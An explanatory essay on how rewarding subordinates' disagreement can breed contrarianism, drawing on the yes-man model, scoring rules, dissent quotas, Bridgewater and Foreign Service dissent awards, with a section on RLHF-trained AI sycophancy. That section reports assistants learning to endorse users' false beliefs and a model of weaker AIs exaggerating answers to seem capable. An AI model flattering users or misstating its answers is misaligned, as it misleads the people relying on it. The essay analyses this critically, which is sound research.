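# Rewarding disagreement with supervisors: how it turns into reflexive contrarianism and how to keep it honest

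## Why disagreement is rewarded, and what can go wrong

Supervisors want independent judgment from their subordinates, but people tend to tell a boss what the boss already thinks, and language models tend to tell users what the users already believe. Organisations and AI developers therefore reward disagreement. An employee or adviser may earn pay or credit for departing from the view of a manager or senior colleague, and an AI model may receive a training signal for departing from the view of the person who uses or oversees it. But a subordinate who gains by objecting may start to object regardless of the evidence.

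Deference usually does little harm. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) points out that it saves deliberation and lets a group act together. Independent judgment is more like insurance, because someone has to be able to see when conditions have changed and the routine is failing, and that ability has to exist beforehand. Even then, whether a group accepts a correct answer depends partly on the rank of the person giving it. Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013) describes an experiment in which one member of each crew knew the right answer to a problem. Crews accepted the answer 94 percent of the time when that member was the pilot, 80 percent when it was the navigator, and 63 percent when it was the gunner. The column also warns that some habitual dissenters act out of negativism or have poor judgment.

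### The yes-man model

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) is the classic economic account of the problem. A firm wants a worker to put effort into finding something out, but has no objective measure of the result, so the manager must judge the work subjectively. The economist Robin Hanson explains the basic mechanism in *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. The manager needs to know some number X, such as how many days a project will take, and has a rough estimate, B. The worker can produce a better estimate, S, with effort. If nobody will ever learn X, the manager can only judge S by comparing it with B, and so pays the worker more the closer S is to B.

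This works fairly well while the worker has no idea what B is, because the worker's best guess at the manager's estimate is then the same as their best guess at X. The worker therefore benefits from making an effort and reporting honestly. But suppose the worker's own analysis points to 100 days, and a remark in a meeting suggests that the manager has about 80 in mind. The report that comes closest to B on average is now somewhere between 80 and 100, and it is closer to 80 the surer the worker is of the hint. The manager receives what looks like a second opinion but is partly the manager's own. The worker also benefits from spending time finding out what the manager thinks, even though this doesn't improve the estimate.

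In this model, workers are drawn to agree because the firm needs to motivate effort, not because anyone is timid or vain. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Conformity also makes the firm more likely to centralise its decisions.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) challenge that trade-off in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showing that an optimally designed contract can get both effort and truthful reports from the worker. They don't establish whether real firms write such contracts. Hanson objects that the original model implies managers should hide B until the last possible moment, yet the bosses of real yes-men usually make their opinions plain. Hanson suggests that these managers have bosses too, who judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. This is conjecture, but if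 it is even partly right, some supervisors who say they want dissent would rather not have it.

### Training on approval

AI developers have built something similar into the training of chat assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer the raters will prefer, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. One side effect is sycophancy, where an AI model agrees with a user more than the evidence supports.

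Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this training makes sycophancy worse. When a user voices a false belief, the effect depends on the answers the assistant would have given before training. If the answers that endorse the belief get a higher average reward than those that correct it, light training pushes the assistant towards agreement. If the corrections get more, it pushes the assistant towards the truth. Under heavier training, a few answers with extreme scores can reverse the direction. The researchers generated 128 answers to each such prompt, half endorsing the error and half correcting it, and scored them with public reward models. The endorsements had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts.

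Raters might prefer agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues offer the second explanation as a conjecture. It closely resembles the yes-man model, in which the judge scores an answer by its distance from the judge's own opinion. The main difference is that the assistant rarely has to guess the user's opinion, because the user often states it in the prompt.

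Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, and 94.3 percent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, though the experts disagreed considerably about which behaviours count. OpenAI withdrew a model update in 2025 and attributed its sycophancy partly to giving too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It is less clear how much harm sycophancy does. In the experiments in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), talking to an AI model made people's choices more accurate on average where a right answer existed, despite the flattery. Reducing sycophancy would therefore not be worth a large loss of accuracy.

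### Three remedies

The simplest way to reward disagreement is to count how often it happens. A firm might expect each reviewer to challenge a certain share of proposals, or ask in appraisals how often an employee spoke up. A developer might give a model a training reward each time it contradicts the user. Counting doesn't require knowing who was right, so it is easy to do but also open to abuse.

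In a second approach, the subordinate records a blind judgment, one made before learning the supervisor's view. In the yes-man model, the subordinate then has no hint of that view and can't shade the judgment toward it. The supervisor can still see afterwards where the two of them differ.

The remaining scheme waits for the outcome and rewards objections that turn out to be right. This ties the reward to the truth, at least when the truth comes out. But if subordinates lose nothing when they are wrong, objecting to everything is a good strategy.

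### Reflexive contrarianism

Reflexive contrarianism means disagreeing with a view because the supervisor holds it, regardless of the evidence. Social psychologists call this anticonformity. Nail, Di Domenico and MacDonald (2013), in *Proposal of a Double Diamond Model of Social Response*, define it as purposefully doing the opposite of what the source of influence suggests, so that the person disagrees in public even when agreeing in private.

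People are seldom contrarian unprompted, at least in the laboratory. In Solomon Asch's 1956 experiment on conformity, the experimenter's confederates gave wrong answers about the length of lines, and about a third of the subjects' responses followed them. Nail and colleagues note that Asch reported one response that moved away from the majority, out of 984 that could have.

Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz (2020) show in theory that the prospect of punishment by others gives people a reason to conform, and the prospect of reward a reason to anticonform. Their laboratory results on factual judgments, artistic preferences and a creative task matched the theory. If the same holds in workplaces, a manager who replaces the fear of speaking up with a reward for it may lead employees to distort their views to stand out rather than to fit in.

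AIs face a version of the same pressure. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which users treat an answer both as information and as a clue to how reliable the AI is. An AI that is weaker than its developer claims can then look better by exaggerating, or pushing its answers further from what the user expected. Sycophancy appears when users check surprising answers more often than unsurprising ones.

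An older experiment shows contrarianism developing gradually. Willis and Hollander (1963), in *An Experimental Study of Three Response Modes in Social Influence Situations*, had 36 students judge whether lines were longer or shorter than a stated length, see a partner's supposed answers, and then revise their own. For 12 of the students, the experimenters made the partner appear right on only 10 percent of trials. They also set up a contest in which a student earned two points instead of one for being right when the partner was wrong. On a conformity scale where −1 means ending up opposite the partner every time, the average for these 12 students fell from 0.07 in the first 20 trials to −0.30 in the last 20. Because the feedback and the contest came together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

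The students who contradicted the partner most tended to call the partner extremely helpful. This was reasonable, since contradicting a partner who is wrong nine times in ten works as well as agreeing with one who is right nine times in ten. Willis and Hollander therefore class anticonformity, like conformity, as "pure dependence behavior". In their scheme, independence is a separate dimension, and an independent person knows what others expect but gives it no weight.

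A subordinate who always disagrees with a supervisor is as predictable as one who always agrees. In both cases, the report depends only on the supervisor's own view, so the supervisor can predict it and learns nothing new from it.

### What an objection is worth

Suppose a supervisor makes 100 decisions and 20 of them are wrong. The base rate, which is the chance that a decision is wrong before anyone has examined it, is 20 percent. A subordinate reviews all 100 and objects to 70 percent of the wrong decisions and 10 percent of the right ones. That makes 14 sound objections and 8 mistaken ones, a dissent rate of 22 percent.

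When this subordinate objects, the chance that the decision is wrong rises from 20 percent to about 64 percent (14 in 22). When the subordinate lets a decision pass, the chance falls to about 8 percent (6 in 78). So the supervisor learns something from silence as well as from an objection. If the decisions are yes-or-no and the supervisor reverses every one that draws an objection, 86 of the 100 end up right instead of 80.

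Compare a subordinate who objects to everything. This one catches all 20 mistakes, which may look impressive in an annual review, but the chance that a decision is wrong, given an objection, is still 20 percent. Someone who objected on the toss of a coin would do no better. In general, with an error rate e, a subordinate who objects to a share h of the wrong decisions and a share f of the right ones gives objections that are correct with probability

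e × h / (e × h + (1 − e) × f).

When h equals f, this equals e, the base rate, no matter how often the subordinate objects. Objections are useful only to the extent that h exceeds f, and a quota that pushed the subordinate well past 22 objections would tend to bring h and f closer together.

### Scoring a forecast

An objection alone does not show whether the subordinate has a mild doubt or is nearly certain. The subordinate can show this by forecasting the probability that the decision is wrong, such as 8 percent or 64 percent. The supervisor then needs to reward forecasts in a way that does not tempt the subordinate to misstate them.

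Weather forecasters faced this problem early. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters were "playing the system" by predicting whatever would score well instead of what they expected to happen. To fix this, Brier proposed a penalty equal to the squared error between forecast and outcome. For a single event, the penalty is usually written as (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

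The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. (John McCarthy, better known for designing the programming language Lisp, first stated the idea clearly in 1956.) The proof takes one line. If the forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when p equals q.

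If a subordinate believes that a decision has a 64 percent chance of being wrong, reporting 64 percent honestly carries an expected penalty of 0.230 under the scoring rule. Lowering the report to 20 percent to please the supervisor raises the expected penalty to 0.424, and exaggerating to 90 percent to look bold raises it to 0.298. The expected penalty increases as the report moves away from the subordinate's real belief in either direction, and it does not depend on the supervisor's opinion.

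Over the 100 decisions, the average penalties look like this:

| Subordinate | Stated chance that the decision is wrong | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always agrees, with certainty | 0% every time | 0.20 |
| Always disagrees, with certainty | 100% every time | 0.80 |
| Knows only the base rate | 20% every time | 0.16 |
| Subordinate in the running example | 64% when objecting, 8% otherwise | 0.11 |

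The third row is the one to beat. Brier made the same comparison with ten real forecasts of rain. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster with no skill could have done no better than to say 30 percent each time, for a score of 0.42; the actual forecasts scored 0.19. (Brier's original formula adds the errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles the figures.)

Properness assumes that forecasters care only about their average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the example of an analyst who thinks a project has a 75 percent chance of success. Under a quadratic payment rule, the honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 50 percent pays 75 either way. A sufficiently cautious analyst will report 50 percent to get the certain 75, and the supervisor will mistake a fairly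 confident opinion for indifference.

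## Setting a target for how often people disagree

A supervisor can count objections straight away, while scoring a forecast means waiting for the outcome. But a reviewer can meet a target for objections without knowing anything about the decisions under review.

### What a high target does

The honest subordinate in the running example objects to 22 of the 100 decisions and is right 14 times. If the firm sets a target of 40 objections, the subordinate has to find 18 more among the 78 decisions that looked sound, and only 6 of those are wrong. If the subordinate can't tell which 6, the extra objections will catch 18 × 6/78 of them on average, or about 1.4. About 15.4 of the 40 objections will then be right, or about 38 percent, down from 64 percent.

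The table shows the same calculation for other targets. Its last column gives the result for a perfect judge, who knows which 20 decisions are wrong.

| Target | Right objections | Mistaken objections | Share right | Share right, perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 (the honest number) | 14 | 8 | 64% | 91% |
| 30 | 14.6 | 15.4 | 49% | 67% |
| 40 | 15.4 | 24.6 | 38% | 50% |
| 60 | 16.9 | 43.1 | 28% | 33% |
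| 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% | 20% |

If the target for disagreement is higher than the supervisor's error rate, even a perfect judge has to object to some correct decisions to meet it. Suppose the supervisor is wrong in a share e of decisions and the target is a larger share d. Right objections can cover at most e of the decisions, so false ones must cover at least d − e, and at most e/d of all objections can be right. With an error rate of 20 percent and a target of 40 percent, a perfect judge has to file at least 20 false objections in every 100 decisions.

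The extra objections take up the supervisor's time and uncover few mistakes. The honest subordinate finds one mistake for every 1.6 objections, but only one for every 13 objections added to meet the target. A supervisor who reversed every decision that drew an objection would get 86 out of 100 decisions right under honest reviewing but only 71 under the target of 40, fewer than the 80 they would get right with no reviewer. They would break even at a target of about 29. In practice, the supervisor would probably start to skim the objections and might then miss some of the 14 good ones.

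A target also gives the subordinate no reason to study the decisions, since someone who objects to 40 of the 100 at random meets it just as well as someone who studies them all.

A消 target for disagreement causes more trouble when it is applied to small batches of decisions. Suppose the firm sets the target at exactly the error rate, 20 percent, but applies it each month to 10 decisions. On average 2 of the 10 are wrong, but in more than a third of months there will be one mistake or none. In those months, even someone who judges every decision correctly has to invent at least one objection to meet the target.

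### When a quota can keep people honest

Economists have a better opinion of quotas than this arithmetic suggests, but they usually mean a quota that fixes an exact number, whereas a dissent target normally sets only a minimum.

Suppose the firm knows that 20 of the 100 decisions are wrong and requires the subordinate to object to exactly 20. The subordinate can't object more often out of enjoyment or less often out of fear, and can only choose which 20 to object to. If the subordinate even slightly prefers reversing a wrong decision to reversing a right one, the best plan is to pick the 20 that look most likely to be wrong.

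*Calibrated Mechanism Design* (2025) formalizes this idea for repeated decisions. The mechanism first acts on a person's reports. If, by the end of a block of decisions, the reports don't match the true frequencies, which the designer knows, the mechanism adds simulated reports to make up the difference. Exaggerating then gains nothing on average, and telling the truth is the best policy. The proof also requires that the person can't profit from swapping reports around while keeping the frequencies the same. A subordinate who wants to protect a friend's bad project and attack a rival's good one would violate this condition.

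Quotas can also help when the supervisor doesn't know what the subordinate wants. In *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023), an adviser controls what information a decision-maker sees, and may have any of a range of motives. The decision-maker does best by fixing in advance how often to take each action, whatever motives the adviser professes.

These results depend on the designer knowing a lot about the decisions. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) finds that a principal who knows nothing about how the circumstances of different decisions are related gains nothing by linking the decisions with a quota or budget instead of handling each one separately. The paper also cites Ball and Kattwinkel (2026), who bound the errors that come from chance variation and from setting the quota at the wrong level. They show that no other way of linking the decisions can improve on their guarantee.

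*Prior-Free Delegation* credits Frankel (2014) with another mechanism, ranking, which looks more practical than a quota for a firm that wants dissent. The subordinate ranks the decisions from most to least doubtful, and the supervisor re-examines as many as time allows, starting at the top. The subordinate never has to call a sound decision wrong, and the firm doesn't need to know the error rate.

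### Estimating the supervisor's error rate

A firm that still wants a numerical target needs to estimate how often the supervisor is wrong. The obvious method is to audit a random sample of past decisions and calculate the share that were wrong. The auditors first have to agree on what counts as wrong, since a sensible decision can turn out badly.

The sample has to be random. In the running example, auditors would find an error rate of 64 percent if they looked only at decisions that drew an objection, and 8 percent if they looked only at the rest. The sample also has to be fairly large. If 20 out of 100 audited decisions were wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 28 percent. Auditing 400 decisions would narrow that range to about 16 to 24 percent.

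Auditors make mistakes too. Say they recognise 90 percent of the wrong decisions but also condemn 5 percent of the right ones. With a true error rate of 20 percent, they will report 0.9 × 20 + 0.05 × 80, or 22 percent. If the firm knows how reliable its auditors are, it can undo the distortion:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 20 percent.

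Even a target that matches the true error rate doesn't quite suit someone whose judgment is imperfect. The subordinate in the running example honestly objects 22 times. A more cautious colleague might object to 40 percent of the wrong decisions and only 2 percent of the right ones, for a total of about 10 objections, 83 percent of them correct. To meet a target of 20, this colleague would have to double their objections by guessing.

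A fixed target can also become outdated. If the supervisor's error rate falls from 20 to 10 percent and people still object to 20 percent of decisions to meet the target, at least half of their objections must be false. The error rate is likely to fall if the scheme works, because a supervisor who learns from good objections will make fewer mistakes. Regular audits would help, but small ones are too noisy to catch modest changes. Chance alone typically moves the result by about 5 percentage points between two audits of 100 decisions each, so a real fall from 20 to 15 percent would be hard to see.

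Error rates also differ between types of decision. Suppose 50 of the 100 decisions are routine and 2 of them are wrong, while the other 50 are novel and 18 of them are wrong. The overall error rate is still 20 percent, so a perfect judge who reviews all 100 can meet a 20 percent target by objecting only to the wrong ones. But if two people split the work by type and each has a 20 percent target, the one reviewing routine decisions must object to 8 correct ones to meet it. The one reviewing novel decisions can stop after finding 10 mistakes, leaving 8 undiscovered.

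### Required negative ratings

Stockbrokers' analysts had a reputation for recommending nearly every stock, and some firms responded with a similar target, requiring more negative ratings. These quotas apply to judgments of companies rather than of a boss's opinions, but both require a certain share of judgments to be negative.

InvestmentNews' *Merrill overhauls stock rating system* reports that Merrill Lynch told its analysts to rate at least 20 percent of the stocks they covered "underperform" and no more than 70 percent "buy". The head of research justified the limits by saying they would bring ratings closer to historical return statistics, which amounts to setting the target from an audited base rate. HSBC went further and told its analysts to publish as many negative recommendations as positive ones, according to Investment Executive. An even split is easier to defend for stocks than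 for a supervisor's decisions. If ratings only compare stocks with each other, half the stocks must do worse than the median, but a supervisor isn't necessarily wrong half the time, or even a fifth of the time.

There is no good test of either rule. The closest evidence comes from *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009), which studied American regulations meant to separate brokers' research from their investment banking. After they took effect, pessimistic ratings became more common and less informative, while optimistic ones became rarer and more informative. Recommendations as a whole became less informative. One would expect this pattern if analysts padded their negative ratings, but the finding is suggestive at most, because the regulations didn't impose a quota and many brokers moved from five rating categories to three at the same time.

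Comparing unlike groups causes trouble even without a formal quota. *Rating on a Curve* (Bhattacharya, Shon and Zhang, 2019) found that analysts who covered a strong group of companies rated the best one less highly than they otherwise would have, and analysts who covered a weak group went easier on the worst. A negative rating therefore meant different things from different analysts. Similarly, an objection from the reviewer of routine decisions would not mean the same thing as an objection from other reviewers.

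### Paying a bonus for each disagreement

The better argument for rewarding disagreement itself is that employees are often penalized for it. An employee who contradicts the boss may miss out on a promotion whether or not the boss was wrong, and a bonus could make up for this.

A simple model shows how large the bonus should be. Suppose the subordinate thinks there is a probability p that a decision is wrong. Objecting to a wrong decision is worth v to them, perhaps because they care about the firm, and objecting to a right one costs them v. Any objection also brings a career penalty c and a bonus b. The expected gain from objecting is

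pv − (1 − p)v + b − c = (2p − 1)v + b − c,

so the subordinate objects when

p > 1/2 + (c − b) / 2v.

If the bonus equals the penalty, the last term disappears, and the subordinate objects whenever the decision is more likely wrong than right. That is the honest policy if the supervisor reverses every decision the subordinate objects to.

If v is 100 and c is 40, a subordinate who gets no bonus stays silent unless at least 70 percent sure that the decision is wrong. The honest subordinate in the running example, who is 64 percent sure when objecting, would never speak. A bonus of 40 lowers the threshold to 50 percent. A bonus of 80 lowers it to 30 percent, so the firm pays for objections that the subordinate thinks are probably wrong. At 140 the threshold reaches zero, and the subordinate objects to everything.

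The firm therefore has to match a penalty that it can't easily observe and that varies from person to person. If a new employee faces a penalty of 70 and a secure senior one faces a penalty of 10, a bonus of 40 matches the average but doesn't suit either of them. The new employee still waits until they are 65 percent sure, while the senior one objects at 35 percent. The firm hears too few objections from people who face large penalties and too many from people who face small ones. It could pay each person according to their own penalty, but everyone would then have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

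Errors in the bonus also do more damage among people who care less about the result. If the bonus is 10 too high, someone with a v of 100 objects at 45 percent confidence, but someone with a v of 20 objects at 25 percent. A person who doesn't care at all will object to everything if the bonus exceeds the penalty, unless failed objections also carry a penalty of their own. Reducing the penalty for objecting is safer, because even removing it entirely can't push anyone past the honest threshold.

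### Required criticism at Bridgewater

Bridgewater Associates, the hedge fund Ray Dalio founded in 1975, is probably the best-known firm to have collected criticism on a large scale. Employees reported business problems in real time in a public "issue log", which Dalio described in a statement published by Fortune (2016). They also rated one another on about 75 attributes. FA Magazine's *In Dalio’s Quest To Outlive Himself, Principles To Become Law* reports that employees were required to give about 15 ratings, known as dots, a week, and that the total had reached about 3 million, or 2,000 per employee. The software gave more weight to raters with a better record. A former intern told Fortune (2024) that the firm encouraged staff to rate their bosses, including the chief executives, and that people spoke more concisely because a rambling comment could earn a negative dot.

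The journalist Rob Copeland gives a much harsher account in *The Fund*, an unauthorised book. According to Allbery's (2024) summary, *The Fund, by Rob Copeland*, Dalio required employees to log ten or twenty new problems every week or lose part of their bonus, then treated even petty entries as a judgment of the person responsible. Daniel (2023), in *Ray Dalio slams 'tragedy' of a New York Times journalist's shocking book*, reports that one dispute was about wrinkled peas in the cafeteria. Copeland also reports that employees hurried to mark down any colleague Dalio had marked down, and that staff altered the software so that Dalio's own rating always stayed on top.

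Dalio calls Copeland's book fiction, and Bridgewater calls it a misleading depiction of its past, but Copeland stands by it. Dalio points out that about a third of employees had stayed for more than ten years, though FA Magazine reports that 21 percent left within their first year. The claim about a weekly minimum for ratings is fairly secure because it appears in a feature for which Bridgewater gave interviews. The claims about a quota for problems and a bonus that depended on it come from Copeland's account.

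If that account is right, Bridgewater's employees found they could easily fill a quota by complaining about trivial things or by criticising someone the boss had already criticised. The second tactic is conformity, but the firm would count it as candour in its statistics. A firm that wants to hear disagreement with supervisors has to count that disagreement separately, because people can criticise a great deal without anyone contradicting the person in charge.

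### Awards for dissent in the Foreign Service

The American Foreign Service Association, the union and professional association of American diplomats, gives prizes for dissent rather than counting it. The Foreign Service Journal (2024) traces the awards to 1967, during the Vietnam War, when political officers at the embassy in Saigon saw their cables edited to remove bad news. There are now four awards, for specialists and for entry-level, mid-level and senior officers, each with a trophy and $4,000. Candidates can't nominate themselves. A nominator has to describe what the person did in no more than 700 words, and a panel of judges decides.

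Winners of AFSA's dissent awards must have shown courage and constructive dissent, but the published criteria don't require that events proved them right. The main protection against empty objections is the judges' discretion, which they seem to use. AFSA gives an award only when it finds a worthy recipient, and 2014 was the first year since 2006 with a winner in all four categories (The Foreign Service Journal, 2014). If AFSA had a target to meet, it would have had to choose someone even when it found no worthy recipient.

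The gaps may also mean that few people were dissenting, or that few colleagues nominated them. The Foreign Service Journal (2008) attributed the gaps to a shortage of nominators. Susan Johnson, then AFSA's president, gave another explanation in The Washington Times (2013), saying that people had begun to nominate colleagues for what would once have been ordinary professional behaviour. This is a mild form of the inflation that a reward for dissent invites. The two winners that year had at least opposed something definite. Theodore Lyng fought a policy of not dealing directly with conservative Muslim leaders in Indonesia, and James Rider's resistance led to the closing of a loophole in passport rules.

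The same article gives figures for the State Department's Dissent Channel, a separate and unpaid route for policy objections. Diplomats sent 42 cables through it from 2007 to mid-2013, compared with 38 in the previous seven years. A senior official, speaking anonymously, thought the quality had fallen and that many cables attacked a policy without proposing an alternative. One official's impression is weak evidence, but someone looking only at the count would have thought dissent had slightly improved.

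AFSA insists that dissent doesn't hurt careers, and says it would struggle to find a winner of its dissent awards who suffered for it. The Foreign Service Journal (2013) reports that most winners of the entry-level and mid-level awards went on to join the Senior Foreign Service. This is little evidence about the penalty for dissent in general, because winners are a handful of people whose colleagues admired them enough to nominate them, and the award itself probably helped them. Diplomats whose objections quietly ended their careers would not be among the winners.

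The penalty for dissent can also change while the award stays the same. In AFSA's *Trust is Gone* (2026), a survey with 1,061 responses from serving members, some diplomats said that reports from the field now had to reflect Washington's political views and that unwelcome news was going unreported. AFSA is in open dispute with the administration, and its respondents chose to take part, so the survey can't show how common this is. But where diplomats fear for their jobs, a small chance of winning $4,000 will not persuade many of them to speak up.

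## Recording judgments before the supervisor speaks

A firm can record subordinates' judgments before they know the supervisor's view, instead of rewarding dissent. Subordinates then can't adjust their judgments to match that view or to differ from it. The firm also doesn't have to decide how much disagreement to expect, because the procedure reveals whatever disagreement exists.

### The procedure

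Suppose a firm wants to know whether a project will finish within 90 days.

1. The supervisor writes down a probability and keeps it sealed.
2. The subordinate studies the project and records a probability with reasons. Here it is 16 percent, because the subordinate expects the work to take about 100 days.
3. The firm reveals the supervisor's figure, which is 69 percent.
4. The subordinate records a revised probability, again with reasons. Here it is 25 percent.
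5. When the outcome is known, the firm scores both of the subordinate's forecasts with a proper scoring rule and adds the two penalties together.

Under the Brier score, the penalties are 0.03 and 0.06 if the project overruns, and 0.71 and 0.56 if it finishes on time.

The firm has to score both forecasts. If it scored only the revision, the subordinate could write anything at first without penalty, and if it scored only the first forecast, the subordinate would have no reason to learn from the supervisor. Paying for the improvement between the two would be even worse, because the easiest way to improve is to start with a bad forecast.

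The supervisor writes down a figure first, so that the subordinate's can't influence it. The question should be about the project rather than the supervisor's plan, since asking "Is this plan wrong?" reveals what the supervisor thinks. A blind judgment is easy to get from an AI model, because a developer can ask the same question with and without the user's view in the prompt.

### Hearing the supervisor first

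Wilks (2002), in *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, asked auditors to judge whether a company could stay in business. Some learned the audit partner's view before they examined the evidence, and others learned it afterwards. Those who learned it first interpreted individual pieces of evidence as more favourable to the partner's view, and their final judgments were closer to it. Telling auditors to speak frankly would not fix this, because the partner's view would already have distorted how they read the evidence.

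In a second experiment, auditors expected subordinates to agree with their supervisors, but they didn't expect agreement to increase when supervisors announced their views earlier. Supervisors who open a discussion with their own opinion may therefore not realise that they are making their subordinates' judgments less independent.

Breast cancer screening provides evidence on a much larger scale. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed 1.12 million screenings. In about a third of them, the second reader could not see the first reader's decision. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second disagreed 38.6 percent of the time without seeing that decision and 33.0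 percent of the time when able to see it. When the first reader saw no problem, the rate of disagreement was almost the same either way.

Among women recalled after any arbitration, 22.1 percent had cancer where the second reader was blind, compared with 20.6 percent elsewhere. The number of cancers found did not clearly differ. Screening centres mostly chose one practice or the other, so differences between centres may explain part of these results. Indeed, first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind, which the blinding can't have caused.

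Independent readers also raise more false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screenings. The first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers, about 21 percent of recalls. Blinded second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers, about 13 percent of the extra recalls. Whether the second reading is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to recall a healthy woman.

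Some deference may be sensible. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that, in 83,265 Scottish screenings, second readers agreed more often with first readers more experienced than themselves. Second readers could choose whether to look at the first opinion, and the data don't show who did. Pairs who agreed more did not find significantly fewer cancers, though the study covered only 11 readers and could have missed an effect.

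### Who should speak first

When people in a meeting speak in turn, having the most junior person begin doesn't always work, as Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001) show in *Information aggregation in debate*. They trace this old rule to the Talmud, which required the lesser judges of the Sanhedrin to speak first in capital cases.

In their model, each expert has a private clue that points to yes or no, and the experts take turns answering publicly. They care only about looking well informed once the truth comes out, and they know no more about their own ability than the audience does. Each expert therefore gives whichever answer seems more likely to be right after hearing the earlier speakers. If the earlier answers make yes seem likely enough, an expert whose clue points to no will conclude the clue is probably mistaken and say yes. The audience can work out that this expert would say yes with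 either clue, so it learns nothing from the answer.

The four-expert example is easiest to follow in odds. Yes and no start out equally likely. A clue for yes multiplies the odds of yes by the chance that the clue is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, and a clue for no divides the odds by the same ratio.

| Expert | Chance that the clue is right | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62.5% | 1.67 |
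| B | 64.3% | 1.80 |
| C | 73.5% | 2.78 |
| D | 83.3% | 5.00 |

Suppose A, B and C have clues for yes and D has a clue for no. Together, the clues give odds of 1.67 × 1.80 × 2.78 / 5, or about 1.67 to 1 in favour of yes.

If the least expert speaks first, A and B say yes and the odds rise to 3 to 1. C also says yes, but a clue for no would have lowered the odds only to 1.08, so C would have said yes either way and the audience learns nothing from C's answer. D's clue lowers the odds from 3 to 0.6, so D says no, and the decision-maker goes with no even though the clues together favour yes.

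If D speaks before C, the odds are 0.6 when C's turn comes. C's clue is now strong enough to change the decision, so the decision-maker can believe C and correctly chooses yes.

With the least expert first, the decision always follows D and is right 83.3 percent of the time. Moving D ahead of C raises that to only 85.3 percent. But Ottaviani and Sørensen also show that with five or more experts of nearly equal ability, there may be no order that brings out everything useful. In a group of five, once the first two agree, the other three will go along with them, even if all three have clues pointing the other way.

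Sealed answers solve this problem when yes and no start out equally likely, but they can fail when one answer is much more likely than the other. Suppose everyone thinks a plan has an 85 percent chance of being sound, and an adviser whose clues are right 80 percent of the time finds a clue against it. The plan still has a 59 percent chance of being sound, so an adviser who has to give a verdict and wants to look competent will endorse it. If two such advisers both have clues against it and compare notes, they will see that the chance is 26 percent. Catonini, Kurbatov and Stepanov (2023) find in *Independent versus Collective Expertise* that separate reports are more informative when the answer is very uncertain beforehand, and that a joint report is more informative when it is fairly certain.

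This problem arises because advisers in these models give yes-or-no verdicts and care about their reputations. If the firm pays an adviser by a proper scoring rule, the adviser can report 59 percent, and the supervisor will notice that this is well below 85 percent. Asking for a probability is therefore better than asking for a yes or no.

### Keeping advice from outsiders

Advisers may also be thinking of people other than the supervisor, such as future employers. *Secret Sequential Advice* (Bag and Sharma, 2016) models two experts who advise in turn, the second after hearing the first. It compares telling outsiders who recommended what with telling them only the final decision. The decision-maker does as well or better when the recommendations are kept secret from outsiders, because the second expert is then more willing to contradict the first. Secrecy works better still if the experts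 can revise their advice after hearing each other, or can say how reliable their information is. In some cases the decision-maker then learns everything the experts know.

The result depends on outsiders eventually finding out whether the decision was right. Bag and Sharma contrast it with an earlier model by Visser and Swank (2007), where outsiders never find out and take the adoption of a project as a sign that the experts agreed. In that case, secrecy encourages experts to conform. A firm that keeps its advisers' names private should therefore still check their advice against outcomes.

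### Experiments with groups

Psychologists study group decisions with a task called a hidden profile. Suppose a committee is choosing between two job candidates. Every member knows the same few facts in favour of the weaker candidate, but each knows only some of the facts that favour the stronger one. The members can find the right answer only by pooling what they know, and they often fail. *Quality of group decisions by board members* notes that groups tend to keep the option most members preferred before the discussion. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes gave all the members the same preferences and paid them for good choices, and groups still had trouble, so differences in what members want don't fully explain the problem.

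Collecting everyone's opinion first and then reading them all out can make a group's decision worse, as Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) found in four experiments reported in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*. In the first three, participants who received made-up information about the other members' preferences were less likely to find the best option than those who received none, because they paid less attention to the facts that came up. This happened even when one of the supposed preferences was for the right option. The fourth found the same effect in groups of three talking face to face. Mojzisch told the British Psychological Society that 90 percent of group discussions begin with members exchanging their preferences.

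This suggests the firm should reveal the subordinate's and supervisor's reasons before their probabilities, so that each considers the other's evidence before learning the other's conclusion. The experiments didn't test this directly.

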